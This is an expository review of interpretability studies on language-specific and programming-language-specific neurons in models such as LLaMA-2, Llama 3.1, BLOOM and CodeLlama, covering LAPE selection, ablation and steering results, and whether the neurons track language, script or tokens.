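A token can complete only one two-word phrase at a time, so compound words are as mutually exclusive as French and Japanese. Yet compound words share neurons, while French seems to have its own. Mutual exclusion can't explain this difference, since it is present in both cases.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the kind of feature. The phrase "social security" is either present or absent, which two tokens are enough to determine. The evidence that a passage is in French comes from many small clues, so a model may represent it as a matter of degree. Interference from another feature would then be hard to distinguish from weak evidence of French. They also argue that features with a large effect on the loss are worth a neuron each, and the language of a passage affects the prediction of nearly every token in it. They did not test these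 explanations. The number of features probably matters too, because there are far more common phrases than neurons, so some phrases have to share neurons.

### Eleven programming languages in two models

Kargaran and colleagues set a harder test, because they included closely related languages such as Java and C#. They used English Wikipedia articles and up to 50,000 GitHub files in each of eleven programming languages: C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust. Their two models were Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and code, and CodeLlama 7B, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on 500 billion tokens, mostly of code.

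They chose neurons using language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which is low when a neuron is active for few languages. They then set those neurons to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Ablating about 400 neurons per language noticeably affected the intended language and had a negligible effect on the others.

When the researchers removed more neurons from Llama 3.1, the gap between the effect on the intended language and the effect on the others widened in most cases, but it stayed smaller for C++, HTML, Java and C#. Kargaran and colleagues conclude that finding specific neurons for languages that closely resemble several others is "not feasible". Their results support a weaker claim, because the gap for these languages was smaller but not absent.

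In CodeLlama, hardly any programming language had neurons of its own by this test. The changes in perplexity were small, and when the researchers removed more than 12,500 neurons, or about 3.6% of the model, perplexity sometimes rose more for other languages than for the intended one. Only English had neurons whose removal clearly harmed it more than the other languages. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that the long second phase of training on code led the programming languages to share neurons, but they did not test this.

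The position of the neurons helps explain why some ablations affect only one language. Both models have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Most of the chosen neurons were in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller concentration in layers 18 to 22. Neurons that LAPE selected for only one programming language were mainly in layers 29 to 31, where the model converts its internal representation into output tokens. Llama 3.1 had more of these exclusive neurons near the output than CodeLlama.

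*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* reports that in Llama 3.1, representations of the same algorithm written in different languages are most similar in layers 8 to 15, which lie between the two main concentrations. This is roughly what range independence would predict if the model separates language from content, although the theorem concerns separate neurons, not separate layers.

HTML's small gap needs a different explanation from those of Java and C#, because HTML has little in common with Java. HTML files usually contain ordinary text and often JavaScript, so HTML is probably the language in the set that most often shares a file with others. Its small gap therefore fits the document account.

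### What separates Go from C#

Both studies included Go, which had a selective neuron in the Pythia model and was not among the four exceptions in Llama 3.1. C# was one of those exceptions, but Gurnee and colleagues did not include it. The difference could come from the documents, the model, the method, the shared tokens or a deeper similarity between C# and other languages.

Co-occurrence within documents is a poor explanation for the difference between Go and C#, because Kargaran and colleagues took both from single-language files. Tutorials that give the same solution in several languages might help explain it. GeeksforGeeks, for example, covers up to seven languages, including C#, Java and C++ but not Go. A model trained on such pages would see C# alongside Java more often than Go alongside either. But the site also covers Python, JavaScript and PHP, which Kargaran and colleagues don't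 list among the exceptions.

The choice of model matters, since the same method produced different results in Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama. But it can't fully explain the contrast between Go and C#, because that contrast appears within Llama 3.1 itself.

The selection method matters at least as much. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* reports ablations in Llama 3.1 of neurons selected by LAPE and by a score that multiplies activation by gradient. The selections include attention units as well as feed-forward neurons. The table shows the percentage change from the intact model in the share of programming problems for which at least one of three attempts passed every test.

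| Ablated set | Units | Go | Java | C++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go, by LAPE | 1,260 | −2.6% | −8.7% | −14.3% |
| Go, by activation and gradient | 315 | −87.7% | 0.0% | −19.2% |
| Random | 315 | −5.3% | +8.6% | −10.3% |
| Java, by LAPE | 1,693 | −2.6% | +4.3% | −5.4% |
| Java, by activation and gradient | 1,008 | +1.6% | −44.4% | −9.0% |
| Random | 1,008 | −21.1% | +3.7% | −24.3% |
| C++, by LAPE | 2,549 | −2.6% | −5.8% | −3.6% |
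| C++, by activation and gradient | 2,290 | −28.1% | −35.8% | −85.9% |
| Random | 2,290 | −29.8% | −14.8% | −34.6% |

The Java rows suggest that LAPE's weak result for Java arose at least partly because the method failed to pick the right neurons. Even for Go, the LAPE neurons made little difference to this test, although Kargaran and colleagues had found a clear effect on perplexity. Perplexity measures next-token prediction on existing code, which is a different task from writing a working program, and the two studies also applied LAPE to different sets of languages.

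The experiment didn't include C#, so it doesn't settle that case. Leaving C# out may also have made Java look more separate. A unit counted as specific to a language only if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other language in the comparison. A unit that mattered equally for Java and C# would fail this test if C# were included, but could pass as a Java unit if it weren't. The same problem would affect any Java neuron from the study by Gurnee and colleagues.

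The table contains some evidence that related languages share neurons. Removing the C++ units cut the Java result by 35.8%, compared with 14.8% for a random set of the same size, while the Go result fell by about as much as with the random set. The C++ set therefore seems to include units that matter for Java but not for Go. However, removing the Java units hurt the C++ result no more than removing random ones. The random baseline is also noisy, since removing 315 random units apparently improved the Java result by 8.6%.

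Neither study shows whether shared tokens or shared computation is responsible. C# aligns closely with other languages, but Kargaran and colleagues note that it also has one of the largest sets of keywords. They could not compare its alignment with Go's because Go was not among the seven languages in their parallel data.

Similarity can't be the only cause either, because the same two languages may share neurons in one model and not in another. In Llama 3.1, removing the Python units chosen by the gradient-based score cut the JavaScript result by 77.6%, compared with 8.9% for a random set. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* also covers Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger, code-specialised model from Alibaba. Removing that model's Python units cut the JavaScript result by only 1.2%, less than removing a random set did. Removing its Java units cut the Java result by 47.6%, compared with 6.4%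 for a random set. Heavy training on code therefore doesn't always prevent programming languages from having their own neurons, although Kargaran and colleagues suspected it had done so in CodeLlama.

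## Language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 and BLOOM

Kargaran and colleagues chose programming-language neurons using LAPE, a score that Tang and colleagues had devised for natural languages. Tang and colleagues compared English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, mainly in two models, LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. LLaMA-2's training text was 89.7% English, and none of the other six languages reached 0.2%. The training text of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, was 34% English, 18% Chinese and 14% French, with no Japanese.

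### How LAPE selects a neuron

A neuron's activation probability for a language, *p_k*, is the share of that language's tokens on which the neuron is active. Tang and colleagues estimated it from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. They rescaled each neuron's seven probabilities to add up to 1 and computed the entropy of the result, which measures how evenly the neuron's activity is spread over the languages:

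*q_k = p_k / Σ p_m*

*LAPE = −Σ q_k log q_k*

Here are two invented neurons:

| Neuron | Active on French tokens | Active on tokens of each other language | *q* for French | LAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0.14 | 1.95 |

Neuron A's probabilities add up to 0.66, so *q* is 0.60/0.66 = 0.91 for French and about 0.015 for each other language. French contributes 0.09 to the score, and the other six languages together contribute 0.38. Neuron B has a *q* of 1/7 for every language, so its score is log 7, the highest possible.

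Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. The score doesn't show how active a neuron is, because it uses rescaled probabilities. A neuron that is active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.01% of other tokens also scores 0.47. They therefore added a threshold, the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 the threshold was 0.515, so a French neuron had to be active on more than half of French tokens.

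A neuron can pass the threshold in two languages. If it is active on 60% of tokens in both Chinese and Japanese and 1% of tokens in each other language, its LAPE score is 0.90, which is still low. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE counts such a neuron as specific to both languages.

Because the cutoff is fixed at 1%, the method selects about the same proportion of neurons from any model, even one with no real specialists, so the number selected is not evidence of modularity. The evidence has to come from how the selected neurons divide among the languages and what happens when researchers remove them.

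### Damage to each language

Tang and colleagues set each language's neurons to zero and measured the change in perplexity on a million tokens of newer Wikipedia text per language. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they compared LAPE with four other methods:

- keeping neurons that were active on more than 95% of a language's tokens;
- using average activations instead of activation probabilities in the entropy formula;
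- comparing the model's weights before and after further training on instructions in a single language;
- choosing neurons at random.

Removing the neurons that LAPE selected for a language mostly damaged that language. When neurons were selected by average activation, removing one language's set sometimes hurt another language, as when removing the Indonesian set damaged Spanish. The other methods produced no clear pattern. LAPE gave similar results in BLOOM and in three other models.

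The researchers also tested how ablation affects whole answers. They translated a set of general questions into each language and had GPT-4 grade LLaMA-2 70B's answers from 1 to 10. Ablating the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese grade from 4.30 to 2.46, while ablating random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. In one case, the model answered a Simplified Chinese question with a mixture of Traditional characters and English.

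The next table subtracts each grade from the grade with random neurons removed, so a larger number means more damage.

| Ablated set | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 1.72 | 0.66 | 0.39 | −0.11 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| French | 0.49 | 1.72 | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 1.65 | 1.34 | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
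| Vietnamese | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Indonesian | 0.51 | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

The largest number in every column is on the diagonal, but removing one language's neurons also affected other languages. The French grade fell almost as much when the Spanish neurons were removed as when the French ones were. Removing random neurons raised the Indonesian grade by 0.26, which suggests that the grades are noisy and that small differences in the table mean little.

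### Which languages share neurons

Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were common to both languages. For comparison, they selected about 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, and the counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, or 1.5 languages per neuron. At that rate, a neuron selected for one language would also count for any given other language at least 11% of the time on average. The Chinese-Japanese overlap is therefore high, but some sharing is normal. (They do not name the model behind the 25% figure.)

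They also infer from the ablations that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in a single language, but the counts don't support this. If the 1% cut selected about 3,500 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model, each was counted under 1.4 languages on average, slightly fewer than in the 70-billion-parameter model.

The document version of partitioned updates would explain the overlap between Chinese and Japanese neurons only if the two languages appeared in the same documents more often than other pairs did. They may have, and so may French and Spanish, but Tang and colleagues report only each language's share of the training data, which doesn't show how often two languages appear together.

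The token version does better. Tang and colleagues attribute the overlap between Chinese and Japanese to characters that both languages use. The two belong to different language families, so common ancestry can't explain it. The table of grades shows a similar pattern among the languages that use the Latin alphabet. French, Spanish and Vietnamese each lost more when the researchers removed the neurons of another Latin-alphabet language than when they removed the Chinese or Japanese ones. Vietnamese isn't related to French, and there is no obvious reason for it to share documents with French more often than with Chinese. Indonesian is the exception, since removing the Japanese neurons hurt it more than removing the French ones. (Whether the neurons track the script itself is a separate dispute, in which *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) takes the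 side of script.)

Superposition allows French to share neurons with Spanish, but it equally allows French to share them with Chinese, because the languages in each pair rarely appear in the same text. It therefore doesn't explain why sharing would follow script. Range independence, with an on/off variable for each language, predicts separate neurons for Chinese and Japanese in LLaMA-2, since together they make up only 0.23% of the text. It could account for the overlap between their neurons if the model encoded "contains Chinese characters" as a separate variable, but the theory doesn't predict which variables a model will encode.

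Later studies confirm the overlap between Chinese and Japanese but find less between French and Spanish. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the whole range of a neuron's activations in each language, not just how often they exceed zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found only 27 neurons specific to Chinese alone and 232 shared by Chinese and Japanese. Replacing the shared neurons' activations with typical values for the other languages raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Doing the same to the 27 Chinese neurons raised the Chinese loss by only 0.009. Neurons shared by French and Spanish made up 13% of the French total and 15% of the Spanish total.

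Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B and three other recent models. In Llama 3.1, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, which the paper puts at about three quarters of each language's set. Dutch and Afrikaans also overlapped heavily, while languages in non-Latin scripts shared few neurons with those in the Latin script. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 12 languages, also reports more overlap between related ones. Swedish and Danish mostly appear on separate pages, so the document version of the hypothesis would predict separate neurons for them. But the two languages share both vocabulary and grammar, so their overlap could come from shared tokens or shared computation.

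The choice of comparison languages also affects the counts. With seven languages, LAPE assigned 822 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to French and 715 to Chinese. When Gurgurov and colleagues used 21 languages, including Italian and Portuguese, the French count was only 269, while the Chinese count was 681. The two studies used different text, but the drop in the French count would be expected if many "French" neurons also respond to other Romance languages. Adding more relatives of Chinese might similarly lower the Chinese count.

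### The English exception

In LLaMA-2 70B, English had 836 language-specific neurons, while each of the other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. The next table compares the counts with each language's share of the training text. It includes the smallest LLaMA-2 model, which is closest in size to the version of BLOOM that Tang and colleagues studied.

| Language | Share of LLaMA-2's text | Neurons in LLaMA-2 7B | Neurons in LLaMA-2 70B | Share of BLOOM's text | Neurons in BLOOM 7B |
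| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 89.70% | 95 | 836 | 33.68% | 445 |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 583 | 5,153 | 18.13% | 653 |
| French | 0.16% | 1,022 | 6,082 | 14.46% | 680 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 838 | 6,154 | 12.16% | 918 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 836 | 4,980 | 3.04% | 551 |
| Indonesian | 0.03% | 1,068 | 6,106 | 1.39% | 2,823 |
| Japanese | 0.10% | 582 | 5,216 | 0.00% | not tested |

This result is hard to reconcile with partitioned updates, which should give English the most neurons in LLaMA-2, since English provided several hundred times as much training text as any of the other languages. Superposition doesn't predict the result either. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the features that mattered most to the loss tended to get their own neurons, and English matters more to LLaMA-2's loss than almost anything else.

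Tang and colleagues speculate that English needs fewer specific neurons because it is the dominant language. This could happen if other languages reuse neurons that the model developed for English. LAPE would not count those as English neurons, because they are active in every language. Some reuse does occur. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that any two languages share about a sixth of the 500 neurons most selective for a given concept.

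The energy penalty in the theory of Dorrell and colleagues suggests another explanation, although they did not apply it to languages. A model can represent whether text is English with a neuron that is active on English or with one that is active on everything else. If the activation is either 0 or 1, the average squared activity in LLaMA-2 is about 0.90 for the first neuron and 0.10 for the second, so the second uses less energy. In BLOOM, where English is about a third of the text, the averages are 0.34 and 0.66, so the first uses less. The neuron counts are consistent with this explanation. English has a sixth as many neurons as the next language in LLaMA-2 7B, but four fifths as many in BLOOM.

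LAPE can't detect a "not English" neuron. If a neuron is inactive on English and equally active on the other six languages, its score is log 6, or 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95. A method that compares whole distributions can detect it, and *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports many such neurons. Of the 188 English neurons it identifies in Llama 3.1 8B, 70% have a negative average activation on English, which is possible because the model's activation function can dip slightly below zero. Across all 188, the average activation is 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages.

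Setting these neurons to zero raised the loss on English by only 0.011, as expected, since they were already close to zero. Giving them the values they usually have in other languages raised it by 1.47. The 61 English neurons that LAPE found in the same model made almost no difference under either treatment. The scarcity of English neurons in LLaMA-2 may therefore partly result from counting only neurons that are active on English and setting them to zero.

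The energy argument also has problems. Language models have no explicit penalty on activity, and the argument doesn't explain Indonesian's large count in BLOOM. The two methods also disagreed about English in Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically for multilingual use. The argument would apply to that case only if English still made up more than half of the model's training text.

### Early and late layers

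Most of the language neurons in LLaMA-2 70B were near the two ends of the model. The second of its 80 layers had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and each of the last four had more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert different languages into a common representation, and that the late layers convert it back into the tokens of a particular language.

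The token version of partitioned updates also predicts two peaks, because languages with different tokens differ most in the vectors entering the first layer and in the tokens the last layers must predict.

BLOOM has only the late peak. Of its roughly 6,100 language neurons (counting a shared neuron once for each of its languages), nearly 90% were in the last five of its 30 layers, and ten were in the first ten layers. Gurgurov and colleagues also found language neurons mostly in the late layers of all four of their models, and in Llama 3.1 they were concentrated in layers 17 to 28. Differences in input tokens between languages are evidently not enough to produce many language neurons in the early layers.

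The LAPE threshold may exaggerate the peaks, because it is the same for every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average neuron is active on 38% of tokens in the first layer and 48% in the last, but on less than 20% in layers 14 to 21. Neurons in the first and last layers therefore pass the threshold more easily. The threshold can't fully explain the peaks, though, because Llama 3.1 has few language neurons in its first layers despite their high activity.

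### Steering the output language

LLaMA-2 70B often answered questions in the wrong language, so Tang and colleagues also tried the reverse of ablation, activating the neurons for the desired language. When they raised each of these neurons to its average activation for that language, the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%. For Vietnamese it rose from 60% to 97%, although the quality of the answers fell slightly. When they switched off the Spanish neurons and switched on the Chinese ones, the model answered a Spanish question in mostly fluent Chinese.

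Kojima and colleagues reported similar control in 2024. They ranked neurons by how well each distinguished one language from the others, then fixed the chosen neurons at their median activation for the target language. They too found language neurons in both early and late layers.

Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 six simple questions in each of 21 languages, switched off the neurons for the language of the question and activated those for another. To activate a neuron, they added its average activation to its current value instead of replacing the current value with the average. With 5% of neurons selected, the model answered in the intended language 55% of the time, compared with 43% when they replaced the values. Languages that were probably rare in the training text were harder to produce.

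The number of neurons selected for a language is a poor guide to this kind of control. Tibetan had 1,492 neurons in Llama 3.1, more than twice as many as Chinese. But when *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested steering into 32 languages, using the instruction-trained version of the same model, LAPE neurons scored only 7.6 out of 100 for Tibetan. The score combines how often the answer is in the right language with how relevant it is. No other method did well on Tibetan, so the model probably can't write much of it. Many of its Tibetan neurons may simply respond to unfamiliar characters.

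Across all 32 languages, using LAPE neurons scored 80.1 on average, and ordinary instructions to answer in a given language scored about 67. The best method scored 84.5 by adding the difference between the model's average activations in the two languages to the vector that passes from layer to layer. A small set of neurons is therefore enough to change the output language in most cases, but the same control is possible without isolating any neurons.

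Related languages can also be hard to separate by steering. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, gave models incomplete factual sentences in Indonesian. They set another language's neurons to high or typical values for that language and checked whether the answer in that language became more likely relative to the Indonesian one. For most target languages, it did in nearly every case. For Malay, which closely resembles Indonesian, setting the neurons to high values worked in 48% of cases in a Qwen model and 57% in a Gemma model, about what an irrelevant change might produce. The same change worked in 86% of cases in a model trained for Southeast Asian languages.

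In six models, amplifying a language's own neurons changed average accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than 1.3 points. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered accuracy on one of the reasoning tests by 3.4 to 7.2 points. These experiments show that the neurons can influence the output, but not that they are necessary for it, which is the stricter standard *CRANE* applies.

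## Whether these neurons are needed, and whether they track language or script

To test whether a model needs its language neurons, *CRANE* chooses neurons by how much they contribute to the model's output, sets them to zero and measures the loss of accuracy. It covers English, Chinese and Vietnamese in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, one of the models on which Tang and colleagues had tested LAPE.

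### Relevance instead of activation

To measure a neuron's contribution, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. The procedure starts with the score that the model gave to its output and works backwards, dividing that score among the units of each layer according to how much each contributed. The total relevance *R* stays the same from one layer to the next:

*Σ R (layer l) = Σ R (layer l − 1)*

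Adding up a neuron's shares over the tokens of a passage gives its relevance for that passage. The researchers collected these values over many passages in each language and computed their kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values dominate:

*kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴*

Here *μ* is the average relevance and *σ* is the standard deviation. A neuron became a Vietnamese candidate if its kurtosis was high on Vietnamese and low on the other two languages, compared with other neurons in its layer. This favours neurons that matter a great deal for a few passages. They may not be needed for other passages in the same language, so evidence that the language depends on them has to come from the ablation.

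To score an ablation, let Δ be the drop in accuracy on the target language, Δ′ the largest drop on either of the other languages, and *S* the accuracy on the target before the ablation. An improvement counts as a drop of zero.

*precision = Δ / (Δ + Δ′)*

*recall = Δ / S*

The score combines precision and recall with the F1 formula, which Gurnee and colleagues also used for their probes. A set of neurons that harms only its own language has a precision of 1. The researchers used a multiple-choice test in each language to compare their neurons with two sets of the same size, one chosen by LAPE and one chosen at random.

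| Selection method | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 0.333 | 0.078 | 0.475 |
| LAPE | 0.001 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.127 | 0.153 | 0.060 |

LAPE's neurons scored close to zero in all three languages, lower than the random neurons. Removing its Vietnamese set slightly improved accuracy on Vietnamese. Removing its Chinese set lowered accuracy only on Chinese, by 0.6 percentage points. The relevance method's neurons scored much higher in English and Vietnamese. The paper reports that the relevance method beat both alternatives in all three languages, but in Chinese the random neurons scored about twice as high as the relevance method's.

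The scores also don't show how much the sets overlap in their effects. The next table is a damage matrix for the relevance-based sets, in percentage points. It is computed from the same accuracies, with the random sets as the baseline.

| Ablated set | Damage to English | Damage to Chinese | Damage to Vietnamese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 7.7 | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| Chinese | 0.1 | −1.5 | 2.6 |
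| Vietnamese | 9.7 | 4.5 | 13.7 |

The Vietnamese set did the most damage in every column. It reduced accuracy on Vietnamese to 22%, about what guessing would give on a test with four options, so the model evidently needs these neurons for that test. But it also needs them for the English and Chinese tests, which means that the set isn't localised in the sense used here. (The Vietnamese test measures reading comprehension and the other two use exam questions, so differences along a row may partly come from the tasks.)

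Results for written answers were similar. The researchers removed the same neurons from the chat version of LLaMA-2 and had GPT-4o grade its answers from 1 to 10. Removing the English set lowered scores by 2.0 points in English and 3.8 in Vietnamese, while removing the Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese score by only 2.1. This test had no random baseline. In the original model, LAPE's English set scored 0.106 on written answers, which is not quite "near zero", though random neurons scored 0.441.

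Tang and colleagues found that the neurons LAPE selects for a language affect perplexity in that language. The two results are compatible because perplexity depends on predicting every token, including word endings and spelling, whereas a multiple-choice answer requires only a single letter. A model could lose some fluency in Vietnamese and still pick the right option.

### Neurons that an on/off count misses

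LAPE may also perform poorly because it records how often a neuron is active but not how strongly. A neuron with activations between 1 and 2 on French and between 0.1 and 0.3 on every other language clearly distinguishes French, but LAPE gives it the worst possible score because it is always active.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the whole distribution of a neuron's activation values in each pair of languages, *k* and *m*:

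*overlap = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_m(v)) dv*

Here *p_k(v)* is the density of activation value *v* in language *k*. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. For each neuron, the method divides the languages into the two groups whose activations overlap least and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. It then keeps the 1% of neurons with the least overlap between groups.

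In Llama 3.1 8B, with the seven languages Tang and colleagues used, the method found 2,972 neurons specific to one language, compared with 4,587 for LAPE. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average on the other languages. On Wikipedia text, the damage per neuron to the intended language was 4.9 times as large as with LAPE's neurons. The size of the change to the activations doesn't explain this. When the researchers shifted the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, the loss rose by only 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

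Part of the advantage, however, comes from replacing the neurons' values instead of setting them to zero. With zeroing, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 2.4, and removing a language's whole set does slightly less damage on average than removing LAPE's (0.37 compared with 0.41), though the new method's sets contain fewer neurons.

The replacement values matter most for English, because many English neurons have their unusual values below zero. The researchers tested these neurons by using them to steer the output between languages. When steering away from English, using neurons with a negative average on English produced the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for neurons with a positive average and 1% for LAPE's English neurons. The positive neurons worked better for switching into English, at 96% compared with 71% for the negative ones. This supports the idea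 that a model can represent English partly through neurons that are active on everything except English.

The interventions also reduced accuracy on whole tasks. On the reading test that *CRANE* used for Vietnamese, replacing a language's neurons lowered accuracy in that language by an average of 4.9 percentage points and left average accuracy in the others unchanged. Replacing LAPE's neurons lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, so they do affect accuracy in at least one model. On a set of school mathematics problems, the corresponding drops were 9.4 and 7.0 points.

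Llama 3.1 8B originally scored 47% on the reading test, where guessing gives 25%, so a loss of 4.9 points is about a fifth of its margin over guessing. These neurons are much more specific to one language than the relevance-based sets in LLaMA-2, but the model keeps most of its ability to read that language without them. Neither method has found a small set of neurons that is responsible for most of a model's comprehension of one language and little else.

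### One language in two scripts

Hindi written in Latin letters has the same grammar, vocabulary and meaning as Hindi written in Devanagari, but nearly all the tokens are different. A model's Hindi neurons should stay active when the script changes if they track the language, but become inactive if they respond to tokens. The opposite comparison is between two languages that share a script, such as Chinese and Japanese, which can have tokens in common even if they rarely appear in the same documents.

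Changing the script tests whether the neurons track language or script. It doesn't by itself distinguish the token account from the document account, because Hindi in Latin letters probably appears mostly on different pages from Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script. Pairs of languages that share a script test the document account better.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* describes a study of both kinds of comparison in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and two models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The researchers took sentences in eleven languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, and used a program to convert them to Latin letters. They made one version with diacritics, such as the line over *ā*, and one without. They then used LAPE to select neurons separately for each version and computed the Jaccard similarity of the sets:

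*similarity = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set*

The similarity between the original and converted versions averaged about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. The researchers also tried keeping the script and shuffling the words of each sentence, which destroys most of the syntax but leaves the tokens largely intact, and the similarity was about 0.60. Chinese, Japanese and Thai were especially stable, often above 0.7. Those languages don't put spaces between words, so a program that split sentences at spaces before shuffling would have left them almost unchanged. But Korean and the languages in Cyrillic script, which use spaces, were also very stable.

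So the selected neurons depend much more on tokens than on word order. The paper calls the sets for the two scripts nearly disjoint, which is too strong for the larger model. If two sets are the same size, a similarity of 0.25 means they share 40% of their neurons, far more than expected by chance when LAPE selects only 1% of the model's neurons.

The neurons may respond to particular tokens rather than to script. The two Latin versions of a language, with and without diacritics, shared only slightly more neurons with each other than with the original. The converted text shared almost none with English, although both use the Latin alphabet. Tokenization could explain both results, because removing a diacritic changes how the tokenizer splits a word, and Hindi in Latin letters forms different sequences of tokens from English.

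Languages that share a script did overlap substantially in their neurons. But some of these pairs, such as Hindi and Marathi or Russian and Bulgarian, are also closely related, so the overlap between Chinese and Japanese is still the better evidence that languages that appear on separate pages can share neurons.

Range independence can also accommodate a separate set of neurons for Hindi in Latin letters, if one chooses suitable variables. In a corpus of only English and Hindi, one variable could represent English and another Devanagari. The two never occur together, and they make up nearly all the text. As with two languages that cover more than half of the data, the best code then includes a neuron that is active only on the rest, which is Hindi in Latin letters. No one seems to have tested this explanation.

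### Whether the models understood the converted text

A model might use different neurons for converted text simply because it can't read it. To check, the researchers had the models translate both versions into English and scored the similarity of each translation to a reference. The results for Llama 3 8B varied widely:

| Language | Original script | Latin letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 |
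| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 |

The researchers conclude that the models understood the converted text and still processed it with different neurons. This conclusion is convincing for Russian and Bulgarian, but hardly for Japanese or Korean. Converting Chinese also loses information, because many characters have the same spelling in Latin letters. From the 1B to the 8B Llama model, the score for converted Hindi rose from 0.14 to 0.42, and the average similarity of the neuron sets more than doubled. Unfamiliarity with the converted text may therefore explain some of the separation, although the two models also differ in size.

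Machine-converted text also poorly reflects how people write. Serbian would be a fairer test of the neurons. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) points out that people use its Latin and Cyrillic forms about equally in everyday life, so a model trained on Serbian should know both.

### Removing the neurons tied to script

Neurons that respond to script might still contribute little to the model's performance, so the researchers also intervened on them. They divided the Hindi neurons into those that LAPE selected in both scripts and those it selected only in Devanagari, then replaced each group's activations with averages from English text. In Llama 3 8B, this multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 7.7 for the Devanagari-only neurons and by only 1.06 for the neurons common to both scripts.

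They also used the shuffled sentences to find another set of Hindi neurons, those that LAPE selected regardless of word order. Setting these to zero multiplied perplexity by 2.8 in Llama 3.2 1B and by 4.3 in Llama 3 8B, while zeroing random neurons had little effect. The smaller model also began to start words in Devanagari and finish them in Latin letters, which it didn't do when random neurons were zeroed. This suggests that some "Hindi" neurons help the model keep writing in Devanagari.

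The paper draws two conclusions from these experiments that are hard to reconcile. The main text links a neuron's importance to being unaffected by changes in script or word order, while an appendix concludes that the neurons most closely tied to script matter most. The Llama results for Hindi favour the appendix, because neurons unaffected by a change of script matter little. Neurons unaffected by shuffled word order do matter, but shuffling preserves the tokens.

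Other results are less consistent. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the Devanagari-only neurons reduced perplexity on Hindi to less than a third of its original value, which the researchers attribute to the model switching to English. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing the neurons common to both scripts more than doubled perplexity on Hindi, the reverse of the pattern in Llama 3 8B.

The perplexity figures look doubtful. The reported ratios and differences imply that the intact Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity above 2,000 on ordinary English sentences, while a working model's perplexity would normally be well below 100. The mixed-script words are therefore better evidence than the exact ratios.

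The neurons common to both scripts may still carry more abstract information. The researchers fitted a simple regression for each neuron, using its average activation in each language to predict facts about that language's family, syntax and sounds. The neurons common to both scripts gave the best predictions. But each regression had only one data point per language, and a successful prediction is evidence that these facts can be decoded from a neuron's activation, which doesn't establish that the model needs the neuron.

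### Features spread across neurons

Although the selected neurons change with the script, a model might still represent "this is Hindi" the same way in both scripts, as a direction across many neurons that each also respond to other things. Researchers can look for such a direction with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. These directions, called features, usually have a more consistent meaning than single neurons.

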